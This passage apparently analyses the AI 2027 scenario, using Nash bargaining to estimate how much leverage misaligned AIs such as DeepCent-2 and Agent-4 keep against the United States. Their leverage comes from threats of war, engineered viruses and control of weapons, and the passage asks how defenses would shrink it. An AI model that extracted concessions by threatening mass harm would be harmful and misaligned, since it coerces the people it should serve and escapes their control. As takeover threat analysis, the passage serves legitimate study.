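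Better defenses would have removed only some of this leverage. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no exact split, but Nash's method can be used to illustrate how it might change. If space is worth 100, the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, then fighting is worth 70 to the United States and 10 to DeepCent-2. A deal avoids the combined loss of 20. They divide this saving equally, so DeepCent-2 gets 10 more than it would by fighting, or 20 in total.

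Suppose the United States has a perfect shield and the war would cost it nothing, but its chance of winning is still 80 percent. DeepCent-2's share falls only to 15, because it might win. If the United States were certain to win, DeepCent-2 could expect to lose 10 by fighting and would have no leverage. A shield that prevents damage is therefore not enough against an opponent that could win. Safer-4's lead was too small for it to count as a dominant AI. In February, its predecessor had sped up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for China's best model.

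A shield would not have made China's government easier to overthrow from the inside, so DeepCent-2 could still have traded its help. It might have accepted less in return, because the United States would have had less to fear from overthrowing the government by force. There was also very little time to build a shield, since the deal came roughly three months after the first superintelligence, when factories were still working on the first large batches of robots.

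In the later scenario, where the weaker AIs do threaten mass death, better defenses would have mattered more. Filters, respirators and vaccines would have reduced the harm Agent-4's viruses could do, which was Elara-3's main reason to give up so much. But Agent-4 also controlled weapons in many countries, so it would have kept some leverage.

The weaker AIs' leverage was also temporary. They made their offer because the United States had far more computing power and would soon outpace them. Elara-3 permanently gave up three quarters of the universe to end a threat that might have lasted a few months. It might have done better to offer something that expired once its defenses were ready.
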